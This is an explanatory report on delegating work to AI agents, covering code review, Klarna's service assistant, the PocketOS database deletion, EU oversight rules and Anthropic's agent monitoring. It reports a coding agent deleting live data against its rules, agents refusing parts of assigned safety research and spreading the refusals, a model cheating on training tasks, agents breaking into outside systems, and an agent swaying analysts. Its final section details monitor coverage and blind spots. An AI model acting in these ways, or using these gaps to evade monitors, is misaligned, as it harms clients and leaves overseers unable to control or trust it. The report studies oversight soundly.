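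Fitting the formula to the results for autocomplete gives a θ of 0.75 and a σ of 0.25. The lower σ makes the limit much tighter, so unlimited code would multiply the next stage's output by only about 1.6. Over the five stages from lines to releases, the predicted gain from autocomplete shrinks to about 9%. The measured gain in releases was 10%, but the researchers chose the two values to fit these figures and call the model highly stylised. Agents did better than the model predicts at the middle stages, probably because they also help with commits and pull requests.

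The same reasoning explains how the company that He and colleagues describe could double its pull requests while it was short of reviewers. Suppose a change takes three hours to write and one to review. Writing ten times faster cuts the total from 4 hours to 1.3, about three times as fast. If the reviewer then spends 15 minutes instead of an hour, the total falls to 0.55 hours, about seven times as fast. The company gained speed partly by shortening human review. The calculation leaves out whatever the reviewer would have found in the other 45 minutes.

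The data from He and colleagues stop when code is merged, so they can't show whether customers received twice as much software. If the pattern Demirer and colleagues found also holds there, customers received much less than that. Eastwood reports in *AI boosts worker productivity* that Demirer advises companies to make teams smaller and move people towards the end of the process, where they merge, release and maintain software.

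### Automated reviewers

Anthropic ran into the same shortage. Its *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* says that code output per engineer had grown 200% in a year and that many pull requests were only being skimmed. The company built a reviewer in which several agents check each change against the whole codebase for logic errors, security holes and features that the change might break. The share of the company's pull requests that received substantive comments rose from 16% before the reviewer was introduced to 54% afterwards.

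He and colleagues found that substantive review had halved, but they counted only comments that people wrote, while Anthropic's figure includes the machine's comments. Both trends could easily occur in the same company.

The reviewer finds more issues in larger changes. InfoQ (2026) reports that the reviewer raised issues in 84% of pull requests with more than 1,000 changed lines, 7.5 on average, and in 31% of those with fewer than 50. Engineers marked fewer than 1% of its findings as wrong. The true error rate could be higher, because an engineer may ignore a wrong finding without marking it.

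Anthropic now has Claude review every proposed code change before it merges. When the company ran this review on its past code, it estimated that Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. All of these bugs had got past the checks of the time, so the result suggests that Claude's review adds something to the work of human engineers. It doesn't show what would happen if Claude replaced them, because the test leaves out the bugs that people caught. Anthropic also doesn't say how many false alarms the review would have raised.

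Such a tool doesn't check for every kind of fault. The Pragmatic Engineer describes a fault on Anthropic's website that annoyed paying customers but that nobody at the company noticed. The code may have worked as its author intended.

Anthropic's reviewer can't approve a change, and according to the product's documentation, *Code Review*, its findings don't block one either, so a person still decides. How much this protects the company depends on what that person does before approving the change. In He and colleagues' study, half the pull requests received an approval without a comment.

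### An operator who could not read the code

Ferris and Bonilla (2026), in *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software*, describe a case in which the developer could not review the code by reading it. She had no formal training in software engineering, but used coding agents to build a working platform for a healthcare practice. The platform handled scheduling and payroll, helped with note-taking, and did less visible jobs such as backups and access control. Ferris and Bonilla interviewed her twice and compared her answers with six months of project records.

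She kept control at the points where an agent's work would have lasting effects. She described each feature and approved or revised the plan. An agent then wrote the code, the project's tests ran, and a separate agent reviewed the change without seeing the conversation that produced it. She tried the result herself in staging, a private copy of the system. Nothing reached the live system without her approval, and the agents had no access to its data. She also decided which lessons went into the rulebook that agents read at the start of each session. For hard decisions, she put the same question to models from several companies and compared their answers.

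"I don't trust a test just because it passes," she told the researchers, so the project recreated particular faults and confirmed that the matching tests failed. When somebody found a real fault, an agent fixed it and looked for similar ones elsewhere.

Ferris and Bonilla compared the accumulated checks with three public lists of common security weaknesses and with American rules on protecting health data. Nobody had consulted these lists while building the checks. The checks covered 69 of the 84 items, or 82%. This is impressive for someone without training, but it shows only that a check existed for each of the 69 items, not that the checks worked. The lists are public, so the models may have learned them during training. The researchers did not assess whether the platform was secure or complied with the law.

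The checks themselves failed in several ways:

- Backup monitors confirmed that steps in the process had happened, without establishing that a usable backup existed.
- An audit stopped running and raised no alarm.
- A report calculated its pass rate only from checks that returned a result. If 10 checks out of 100 never ran and the other 90 passed, such a report would show 100%.
- A monitor mistook long-running work for a failure and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted the practice's operations.

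The operator could see whether a page worked in staging, but for a backup she had only a reassuring signal from software. Adding another agent to watch the first gave her one more signal to judge. The reviewing agents also came from the same family of models as the agent that wrote the code, so they may have missed the same problems.

The study covers one platform and one operator, who helped design the process she was describing. It doesn't compare the platform with one built another way, so it can't show that her method prevented faults. The failures are more useful evidence, because each one happened and the researchers looked for it in the records.

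### Does a person need to read the change?

Some engineers think people must read any change that could do serious harm. A reviewer may notice a missing permission check that nobody wrote a test for. People who read code also learn how the system works, which they will need to know when it breaks. The silent failures in the healthcare platform support this view, as does the finding that Anthropic's reviewer would have missed two-thirds of past bugs.

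Amazon's experience might have tested this view, but the accounts conflict. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* cites internal documents, obtained by the *Financial Times*, that link a series of outages to changes made with AI. Junior and mid-level engineers reportedly now need a senior engineer's approval for such changes. Amazon told Fortune (2026) that only one of the incidents was related to AI, that none involved AI-written code and that it has no such approval rule. Without the incident reports, the episode is weak evidence for or against this view.

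The opposing view is that thorough tests, gradual release and quick repair are enough. The OpenAI team that made human review optional worked this way. Human review has also always been weaker than its defenders sometimes assume. Even before the surge, people at He and colleagues' company commented on only about 39% of pull requests, and Anthropic's engineers had missed all the bugs behind its incidents. The steady revert rate at He and colleagues' company also fits the opposing view, but it reflects only faults that somebody noticed within weeks or months.

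Some projects already merge some changes without review, and they skip tests most often. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that, in these projects, 69% of agents' changes to tests went unreviewed, compared with 41% of their reorganisations of existing code and 25% of their bug fixes. A team that relies on tests instead of reading the code has a particular reason to review the tests, even if skipping them looks like sensible sorting by risk.

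The two sides can agree about many particular changes. If an agent misplaces a button, users will see it and the team can restore the old version in minutes, so reading the code first gains little. But if an agent breaks the backups, nobody may notice until they need one, when restoring the old code won't recover the data. A company therefore has to ask how soon it would notice a fault and whether it could undo the damage. The size of a change is a poor guide to either, since a single line can remove a permission check.

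He and colleagues advise companies to decide in advance which changes may skip human review, set targets for how deeply people review the rest, and track the code nobody reads. A company could also have engineers carefully read a random sample of the unread changes it merged. If 3 out of 100 had serious faults, a company merging 1,000 unread changes a month could expect about 30 of them to have serious faults. He and colleagues had no such count, so they could not tell whether quality had held steady or whether fewer people were able to notice a decline.

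## The limits of delegation at Klarna and PocketOS

A reviewer can stop a bad software change before customers see it, but a customer service assistant answers customers directly, and an agent with access to live systems can alter them before anyone has looked. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, gave most of its customer service chats to an AI assistant in 2024 and began recruiting people again in 2025. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database (the live records clients work from) of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms.

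### Klarna's first month

Klarna lets shoppers buy now and pay later. In February 2024 it announced the results of one month with an assistant built on OpenAI's models. OpenAI's *Klarna*, a customer story, gives the same figures:

| Measure | Klarna's figure |
|---|---|
| Conversations | 2.3 million, two-thirds of all service chats |
| Staff equivalent | 700 full-time agents |
| Time for a customer to resolve a problem | Under 2 minutes, previously 11 |
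| Repeat inquiries | Down 25% |
| Customer satisfaction | On par with human agents |
| Expected effect on profit in 2024 | $40 million |

The staff figure is hard to reproduce. If each of those chats had taken an employee 11 minutes, they would have filled about 420,000 hours, a month's work for roughly 2,600 people. Seven hundred people would have had less than three minutes for each chat. The gap may have an innocent explanation, since the 11 minutes may include time spent queueing and human agents often handle several chats at once. But if the 11 minutes were mostly queueing, the faster service shows that the assistant was always available and little about the quality of its answers.

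The satisfaction score is also hard to interpret, because people still handled about 1.15 million chats that month, probably including more of the difficult ones. If the assistant had the easier cases and only matched the human score, it may have done worse work.

Klarna also had reasons to publicise good results. Fortune (2024) reported that the company was approaching profitability, was said to be considering a stock market listing, and had changed how it hired because of the assistant's apparent success.

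### How quality can fall while the figures improve

In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given cost too much weight in organising the work, and that "what you end up having is lower quality". Klarna had stopped hiring for more than a year while it concentrated on AI, according to the Bloomberg report, which The Star published as *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people* (2025).

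Many people took this as an admission that the chatbot had failed. But Klarna had also outsourced more of its operations during its leaner years, so some of the poor service may have come from contractors. Siemiatkowski was giving his judgement, which figures from a single month in 2024 can't confirm or refute.

Averages could hide such a decline. Suppose 900 of every 1,000 chats are simple and 100 are difficult. Human agents resolve 95% of the simple ones and 80% of the difficult ones, while an assistant resolves 98% and 40%. Moving every chat to the assistant cuts the average time from 11 minutes to two, and the share of cases resolved falls only from 93.5% to 92.2%. But the number of difficult cases left unresolved triples, from 20 to 60. Those customers might be disputing a debt or reporting a stolen card, yet they would barely affect the average satisfaction score.

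Repeat inquiries are a better measure because they can reveal chats that ended without solving the problem, but they also fall when customers give up. A company would learn more by having experienced staff read a random sample of closed chats and grade the simple and difficult ones separately.

### When a person takes over

Klarna responded by making it easier to reach a person. Siemiatkowski said customers should know there will always be a human if they want one, according to PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*. The company was testing an arrangement he called "Uber-type", in which remote workers log in when needed, and hoped it would eventually replace the company's few thousand outsourced agents.

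The reversal was smaller than the headlines suggested. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that Klarna was still not replacing employees who left, and that the freelance service agents were the exception. March (2025) reported in *Klarna Isn’t Backing Down from AI in Customer Service* that Siemiatkowski clarified his remarks less than two weeks after the interview. *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support*, a summary by the research firm Sacra, describes the resulting division of labour, in which AI takes the easy questions and people provide what Siemiatkowski called VIP service.

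The assistant's share of the work then grew. On an earnings call reported in Observer's *Klarna’s First Public Earnings Report* (2025), Siemiatkowski said that by November 2025 it was doing the work of more than 850 full-time employees and had saved $60 million. Sacra gives the same staff figure for early 2026. Siemiatkowski still did not think hiring was the right approach. In November 2026 Klarna (2026) reported 122 million active consumers, 7% more than a year earlier, and 12% more revenue. Its headline results concern payments and lending, so they don't show whether service has improved.

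Any arrangement like this depends on escalation, which means passing a case from software to a person. The simplest method is to let customers ask for a person, but this misses anyone who accepts a wrong answer because it sounded right. An assistant can also pass on a case it can't solve, if it detects the problem. For the worst problems, a company can skip the assistant, for instance by sending every fraud report to an employee.

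The share of chats an assistant handles is a bad target because a company can raise it by hiding the button that reaches a person. Escalation also means that staff who used to get a mix of quick and hard questions now get mostly hard ones, each with a conversation to read first. A manager who still expects the old number of cases per hour will push them to rush.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

A poor answer from Klarna's assistant affects one customer at a time, but a single action by an AI agent at PocketOS affected every client. The founder, Jer Crane, published his account a day later in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. He says that the code editor Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's test environment when it ran into a problem with login details and tried to solve it by deleting a storage volume.

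The agent had access to a credential with more power than its task needed, and it could take irreversible actions without a person's approval. It took nine seconds to delete the volume that held the live database. Railway, the hosting company, kept the volume's backups in the same place, so they were deleted too. Crane told Aquino (2026), for the IBM article *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business*, that he was at his computer at the time and that his phone then filled with messages about systems going down.

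The next morning, a Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. The newest backup Crane could find was three months old. He restored it and spent the day helping clients rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the rest of the data. It recovered the data on Sunday. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told Leib (2026) for the ABC News report *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that his team had restored the data within 30 minutes of speaking to Crane. Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site for events such as fires and hardware failures. Abdelwahab writes in Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that the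 customer got all its data back.

The data was therefore recoverable throughout the weekend, but the people dealing with the emergency did not know it. Railway's staff may have believed it was gone for good. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's support forum about another customer's data, deleted on 13 April, a Railway employee described the deletion as immediate and permanent. A backup is of little use in the first day of an emergency, when clients most need it, if nobody knows how to restore it.

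### What the suppliers changed, and who was to blame

Railway's website already let people undo a deletion for 48 hours, but its API, the interface that other programs use, deleted volumes at once. That may have seemed reasonable when those programs were scripts engineers had written for a purpose. An agent chooses its actions as it goes, and this one used the API. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced on 1 May that the 48-hour delay now applied to both. The company also delayed the deletion of backups and promised to make it clearer what each credential can do.

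Crane and Railway disagree about the credential. Crane created it to manage web addresses and did not know it could also delete data. He says Railway offered no way to limit what a credential could do. Abdelwahab says credentials with narrower access existed, but concedes that the setup steps did not make the right choice obvious and that the easiest route gave too much access. On either account, a careful customer could have made the same mistake.

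Cooper called the culprit a "rogue customer AI", which places the fault on the customer's side. Tom's Hardware thought Railway appeared to admit some fault in its post. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* faulted PocketOS for letting the agent work with production-level access instead of keeping it strictly in a test environment. Crane had meant to keep it there, but the boundary between test and live systems depended mainly on his intentions and the agent's instructions.

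Those instructions included a rule against destructive commands that the user had not requested. When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed instead of checking. Many reports quoted this as a confession. The reply is good evidence that the agent had the rules in its context, but it is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a model asked to explain a mistake will write a plausible explanation whether or not it is correct.

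Crane concludes that written instructions can't be the only protection and that the limits have to be built into the systems an agent uses. Some of the developers on Reddit agree. Abdelwahab recommends connecting agents through Railway's newer service, which offers a fixed set of tools, and claims that this makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue. That claim is too strong, because a fixed set of tools limits what an agent can do but doesn't stop it from choosing the wrong tool.

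### Four questions to ask before delegating

Together the two cases suggest what a manager should ask before letting an agent act alone.

| Question | Klarna's assistant | PocketOS's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Can someone undo the act? | Often, if the customer complains | Only through backups the customer didn't know about |
| How much can it damage? | One customer per chat, though the same error can recur in thousands | Every client at once |
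| Who approves it? | Nobody, unless the customer asks for a person | Nobody |
| Who answers for it? | Klarna | PocketOS to its clients, with its suppliers in dispute |

An undo period works only if someone notices the mistake in time. Crane knew within minutes, but if the agent had deleted an archive that clients open once a year, 48 hours would have passed before anyone noticed. Some actions can't be undone, such as sending a confidential file to the wrong person. For those, a company needs approval beforehand or a delay before the action takes effect.

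The damage an agent can do depends more on its permissions than on its task. A manager who considers only the task will underestimate the risk, as happened at PocketOS with "routine work in the test environment". The risk also grows with the number of tasks. If an agent makes a destructive mistake once in 10,000 tasks, someone who gives it ten tasks a day can expect one about every three years, and a company that runs 1,000 a day can expect one every ten days. This is one reason Anthropic, which has many more agents than that, monitors them while they work.

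People stop reading approval requests when almost all of them are fine. If an agent asks permission 200 times a day, the dangerous request will probably get the same quick click as the rest, so it makes sense to require approval only for the few actions that are both harmful and hard to reverse. Crane adds that the agent must not be able to give the approval itself. A box that requires typing "delete" doesn't stop an agent, because the agent can type, but a message to the owner's phone would.

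### Who is the agent's boss?

People have argued most about the last question. Jared Spataro, a marketing executive at Microsoft, wrote in 2025 that every worker would become an "agent boss" who builds, delegates to and manages agents. ITPro's *How the rise of the AI ‘agent boss’ is reshaping accountability* contrasts this prediction with a survey by Asana, which makes work-management software. A third of the 2,025 office workers surveyed in Britain and the United States did not know whom to contact when something went wrong with AI.

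James Cook, a consultant at IBM, told Aquino that the problem gets worse when an agent's work crosses departments. His example is an employee who asks about parental leave. The agent explains the policy, calculates what she is entitled to, suggests a plan and files the request. If she gets the wrong amount of leave, the fault could belong to HR, IT, compliance or whoever runs the leave process. Cook wants the company to decide in advance who is responsible.

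Aquino also quotes Francesca Rossi, who leads IBM's work on responsible AI and argues that only a human can be accountable for what AI produces. Few people in this debate disagree, but the principle doesn't settle which human is accountable. Crane was the agent's boss in the ordinary sense, since he gave it the task and was watching, but he could not have stopped it in nine seconds and did not know what its credential allowed. A person can fairly be held accountable for an agent only if she can see and restrict its permissions and reconstruct afterwards what it did. Alexander Feick of the security company eSentire told ITPro that companies should keep a record of who started each piece of work, what it changed and which checks it passed.

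Ferrazzi and Smith (2026), in *Your AI agent can be a teammate*, cite research by Emma Wiles of Boston University, who found that people caught 18% fewer errors when work was described as coming from an "AI employee" rather than a chatbot. Ferrazzi and Smith, who advise companies on teamwork, conclude that firms should keep the idea of a teammate and supervise the agent properly. Dropping the label would be simpler, since that is what the study varied.

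### Should managing agents pay like managing people?

Many companies base managers' grade and pay partly on how many people report to them. In a November 2026 piece in The Irish Times, a *Financial Times* columnist asked HR executives and specialists what should happen when agents replace those people. Kit Krugman, chief people officer at the supply chain company Altana, said one could argue for treating everyone who runs agents as a manager and paying them accordingly. She said both people and agents need direction and feedback, though people are more volatile.

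Everyone the columnist spoke to agreed that a manager who halved her human staff and brought in several dozen agents would not take a pay cut. This is the view of a handful of people, and it doesn't show what companies pay. They may also be describing a transition, because protecting an existing manager's salary is easier than deciding what to offer someone who has only ever managed agents.

Counting agents as if they were staff would work badly. A company has to pay for each new employee, which discourages managers from hiring just to look important, but an engineer can start twenty agents in a minute. The number of agents is also a poor guide to workload, as Sumner's handful of workflows for the Bun port showed. Brian Elliott, a former executive at Google and Slack, told the columnist that he runs no more than two or three agents at once.

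A company could instead base a manager's pay on the harm her agents could do, since she would have to answer for it. But that would reward her for giving them more power than they need. Paying for results avoids both problems, but the company has to know which results are good, and Klarna's first figures show how easily a company can misjudge them.

### How many companies face these questions

*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), McKinsey's annual survey, suggests that large companies are scaling AI agents quickly. McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in May and June. Among those at organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, 40% said their employer was scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share at smaller organisations stayed at about 22%.

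"Scaling" here means scaling in at least one part of the business, so a bank that uses agents only to reset passwords could count. The answers come from individuals. Of those who described their own use of AI at work, nearly three-quarters were executives or senior managers, who may not see how agents behave from day to day.

The survey shows less evidence of a financial return. In 2026, 37% of respondents credited AI of any kind with some effect on operating profit, about the same as in 2025. In 2025, 32% expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year, but only 14% reported in 2026 that it had. Klarna went further than most, but its chief executive still concluded that customer service needed more people.

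Tinkoff and colleagues also single out the 6% of respondents who report the largest gains. This group was more likely than the rest to have decided when a person must check a model's output, and to be working on the risk of unauthorised or unintended actions. But the group has only 92 people, and they also use more agents, which gives them more reason to worry about such actions, so the comparison can't show that the controls produced the gains.

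### Article 14 and the stop button

European law will require human oversight of some AI systems. The duty is in Article 14 of the EU's AI Act and covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Under the current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures must suit the system's risks and its degree of autonomy. The people assigned to oversight must be able to:

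- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output, known as automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse what it produces
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a halt in a safe state

When a system identifies someone remotely from their face or other physical traits, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

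These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force six days earlier postponed them. They will now apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027 and, as the industry association Leaseurope explains, to systems built into products from 2 August 2028. The stand-alone group includes AI used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review. Article 14 would probably not have covered the assistant or the coding agent, because answering refund questions and editing a rental company's software don't obviously belong on that list. It might well cover a system that assessed whether a Klarna customer could borrow.

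Even where the article applies, a stop button protects people only from harm that unfolds slowly enough for someone to press it. The Act's accompanying explanation, quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, also calls, where appropriate, for built-in limits that the system cannot override, and for overseers with the training and authority to do the job. At PocketOS, a built-in limit on the credential would have prevented the deletion without anyone having to react in time.

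## How Anthropic watches 30,000 agents

Crane was at his computer when a single agent deleted PocketOS's database, and he could not stop it. Anthropic has too many agents for anyone to follow each one. In August 2026, about 30,000 were doing research and engineering work at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published on 17 September, describes how the company supervises its agents. The post also covers the share of AI research that Claude leads and how computing power is divided. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that Anthropic wants other laboratories to take the same measurements, days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on them to slow down together.

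### Two monitors and a few people

When an agent tries to do something, such as delete old test results to tidy up storage, software called the online monitor first checks the action and either allows or blocks it, usually within seconds. Anthropic says every action on the platform goes through this check. Afterwards a second system, the offline monitor, reads transcripts (records of what the agents did) and flags suspicious ones. Other software reviews the flagged transcripts, and the highest-priority cases go to a person.

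Mint gives the volume at each step:

| Step | When | How many |
|---|---|---|
| The online monitor checks a decision | Before the action | More than 1 billion in August |
| The online monitor blocks it | Before the action | About 1 in 47,000 |
| The offline monitor flags a transcript | After the action | About 100,000 a week |
| A person examines a case | After automated review | About 50 a week |

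At a rate of one in 47,000, a billion decisions led to about 21,000 blocks in the month, or nearly 700 a day. If each case is one transcript, a person reads one in every 2,000 flagged transcripts.

The second system is necessary because some problems show up only across many actions. One agent that copies a customer record may be doing its job, but forty agents that each copy a few hundred records may not be. Anthropic now offers customers a similar system. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026), software looks for patterns across many requests and opens cases for the customer's security team to investigate. The cases don't include the conversations, so the team has to look those up in the customer's own storage.

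### What is left for people to do

People could not approve every action. Approving August's billion decisions at ten seconds each would have taken 2.8 million hours, a month's work for about 17,000 people. In a study covered in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, Anthropic also said that requiring manual approval for every action creates friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

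A small team could not read every flagged transcript either. At ten minutes each, reading 100,000 a week would take more than 400 full-time reviewers, while one person could read 50 in about a day. A long list of alerts can also make reviewers worse at their job. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) gives the example of cybersecurity, where analysts face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and 71% of staff in security operations centres report burnout.

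People therefore set the rules, examine a small sample of the work and decide the hardest cases. In Sheridan's terms, they still plan, teach and learn, but software does nearly all the monitoring and most of the intervening. A rule they give the online monitor, like any rule in a harness, applies to every agent on the platform.

The sample is also not random, because software picks the 50 cases it ranks as most serious. This is sensible when reviewers are short of time, but they see only problems the software has already recognised, so they don't learn what it misses.

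The number of cases people read has not changed much. In June, Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026) put it at roughly thirty summaries a week, citing an analysis by researchers at the University of Oxford and SaferAI, who relied on what the companies had published. At that time, both Anthropic and OpenAI reviewed their internal coding agents after a session had ended, so a warning could arrive when the code was already part of the product. The check before each action is a real improvement on that.

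Monitoring agents with software instead of people also costs money. Srikumar and Nguyen cite Anthropic's finding that one kind of real-time check on a model's output can raise the cost of running the model by more than 20%. In a sample week in July, about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development went to safety work. Soni writes in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that the company calls this estimate conservative, because it counted work as capability work when it helped safety and capability equally. The 6% also includes research on alignment and testing, so it doesn't show how much computing power went to monitoring.

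### How much the monitors miss

According to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026), Anthropic measures oversight by coverage (how much of the agents' activity the monitors check), latency (how long a review takes) and escalation rate (how often the monitors flag something). None of them measures accuracy, so a monitor that blocked one action in 47,000 at random would produce the same three figures.

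Reading transcripts that the monitors passed would help, but serious misconduct is probably rare, so people would have to read a lot of them. If they read 50 unflagged transcripts a week and never found serious misconduct, it would take more than 11 years to be reasonably confident that fewer than one in 10,000 contained any.

Staging attacks is much faster, because the company knows how many there are to find. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, recommends that companies report the share of staged attacks that the software sends to a person, the share of those that the person then escalates, and the delay before anyone detects an attack. If the software sends 90 of 100 attacks to reviewers and they escalate 80% of those, the company catches 72. OpenAI reported that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had flagged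 independently, which GovAI considers weak evidence because employees may notice only obvious cases.

Anthropic has published one detection rate, for a different system that watches models during training. MINT Research's *Agents and AI Security* (2026) describes a model that had learned to cheat on its training tasks. When researchers replayed the training run through Anthropic's usual monitors, the monitors flagged 97% of the tasks in which the model cheated at least 1% of the time. But the model said in its written reasoning that it was cheating, which made it easier to catch. Standard automated audits of the model's behaviour scored it about the same as the version from before the training.

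A monitor that checks for forbidden actions can also miss work that an agent leaves undone. According to Webull, Anthropic disclosed that Claude agents had refused parts of an assigned task, which people discovered only in a manual review three days later. *AI AgentSecurity & Supply Chain* (2026) adds that the task was safety research and that the refusals spread between agents through a shared notebook. The agents had not breached any safety defence, and the staff in charge had been watching high-level metrics rise instead of reading the work.

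The 100% figure applies only to the busiest platform. Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026) reports that in mid-July Anthropic was still reviewing only a 0.2% sample of some of its internal traffic. By the end of August, the company had extended the offline monitor to "most other forms" of internal work by its most advanced agents, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

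It is also unclear what the offline figures count. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the offline monitor flags one or two transcripts in every 1,000. If that produces 100,000 flags a week, the monitor must read 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, and the billion decisions in August would average only two to four per transcript. Either a transcript records a short piece of work or the offline monitor covers much more than the 30,000 agents.

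### Mistaken blocks

Some of the 21,000 blocks must have been mistakes, and the proportion could be large even if the monitor is very good. If it wrongly stopped one harmless action in 100,000, it would make 10,000 mistaken blocks in a month, nearly half the total. A mistaken block may lead an agent to abandon useful work, and staff who see many of them may start to ignore every block.

The share of blocks that were mistakes would be easy to measure, unlike the rate of missed harm. Careful readers could review a random sample of 400 of the 21,000 blocked decisions and estimate that share to within about five percentage points. They would need to agree on what counts as a mistake. Blocking an agent from deleting files nobody wanted is unnecessary, but some supervisors would prefer that caution.

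### Models that watch models

AI models do part of the monitoring. According to Diario TI, Anthropic's offline monitors run on weaker models than the ones they watch. A weaker model may fail to follow what a stronger one is doing. A monitor built on the same model would follow more of what it does, but could overlook the same problems, as the reviewing agents on the healthcare platform may have done. A model from another company would be more independent, but Anthropic would have to show an outsider its most confidential work.

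Monitors at all three big laboratories also depend on reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts, and the companies themselves regard this as fragile. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, has tracked how easy it is to monitor new models before their release. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected. A detection rate measured this year may therefore be too optimistic for next year's models.

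A person at the end of the process provides a more independent check, but not a fully independent one. Anthropic's researchers tested this with 50 professional data analysts, in an experiment described in The Insider's *Аналитики в 86% случаев принимали решение, к которому их подталкивал ИИ-агент*. Each analyst used Claude Code to advise a fictional farming cooperative and made four choices, each between two defensible methods. A coin toss decided which method the agent would argue for, and the agent was not allowed to mislead anyone. The analysts chose the agent's method 86% of the time, compared with about 50% expected without its influence. Afterwards, 77% gave its arguments as their reasons, but only 15% mentioned that the arguments came from the agent.

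The researchers had deliberately strengthened the agent's preferences, and analysts who worked with AI were faster and made fewer serious errors. The result is still relevant to the 50 weekly cases, because a reviewer who starts from a software-written summary may accept its account of what happened. It would make sense for her to read part of the original transcript first.

### What the two laboratories changed

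In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a test. Anthropic also disclosed incidents in its security testing that summer, and both labs then changed how they work.

Anthropic first stopped external cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models, as Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents* reports, and paused its riskier training exercises for several weeks. By 31 August most of that training had resumed, but some exercises still needed human review.

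Anthropic also tightened approval. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* lists new conditions for outside testers, who must confirm before every test that the environment is isolated, keep cybersecurity tests offline by default, define what a model can reach and monitor it throughout. In Anthropic's own tests, a new monitor can end a task and alert a person. Anthropic is also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

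OpenAI said in October that it would disconnect the training of its most advanced models from the internet. For models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, its flagship, it now monitors every test and every run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. It has also begun publishing regular reports on its models' unexpected behaviour.

Staffing looks like the weaker part of OpenAI's arrangements. Diario TI reports that, outside the training of the company's most advanced models, alerts reach the people responsible only during working hours. An alert at six on a Friday evening could wait 63 hours, until nine on Monday morning.

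An alert also needs to reach someone with the authority to act. The Oxford and SaferAI researchers found no named owner for several duties in published safety frameworks, including the power to pause or restrict a model. One named role could approve a model for temporary use before an audit was complete, but they found none responsible for withdrawing it. Each company may well have assigned these duties without disclosing it.

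### Outside reviewers

Almost all the figures so far come from the companies they describe. METR has the most experience of any outsider in checking them. Its researcher David Rein spent three weeks in March testing part of Anthropic's monitoring and found several faults, one of which the company fixed within a day.

In October METR reviewed the section of Anthropic's August risk report on agents acting against their developer's wishes. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* "relatively lightweight" because they worked from the report alone. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut parts of it, but did neither. According to Diario TI, the reviewers agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because the safeguards were strong. If so,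 the same safeguards could become inadequate as the models improve.

METR got much more access for a later assessment of how far AI speeds up Anthropic's research. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says it could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argued in a statement carried in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. That seems a fair reason to withhold a training method, but it would be a much weaker reason to withhold the share of staged attacks that a monitor catches.

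Next, Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. The evaluators would verify safety practices, report incidents and track measures like the ones in Anthropic's September post.

Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that the first of these evaluators is the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic will pay for the work, and the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratory they assess. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own money, and it says standards for access, reporting and funding are still unsettled.

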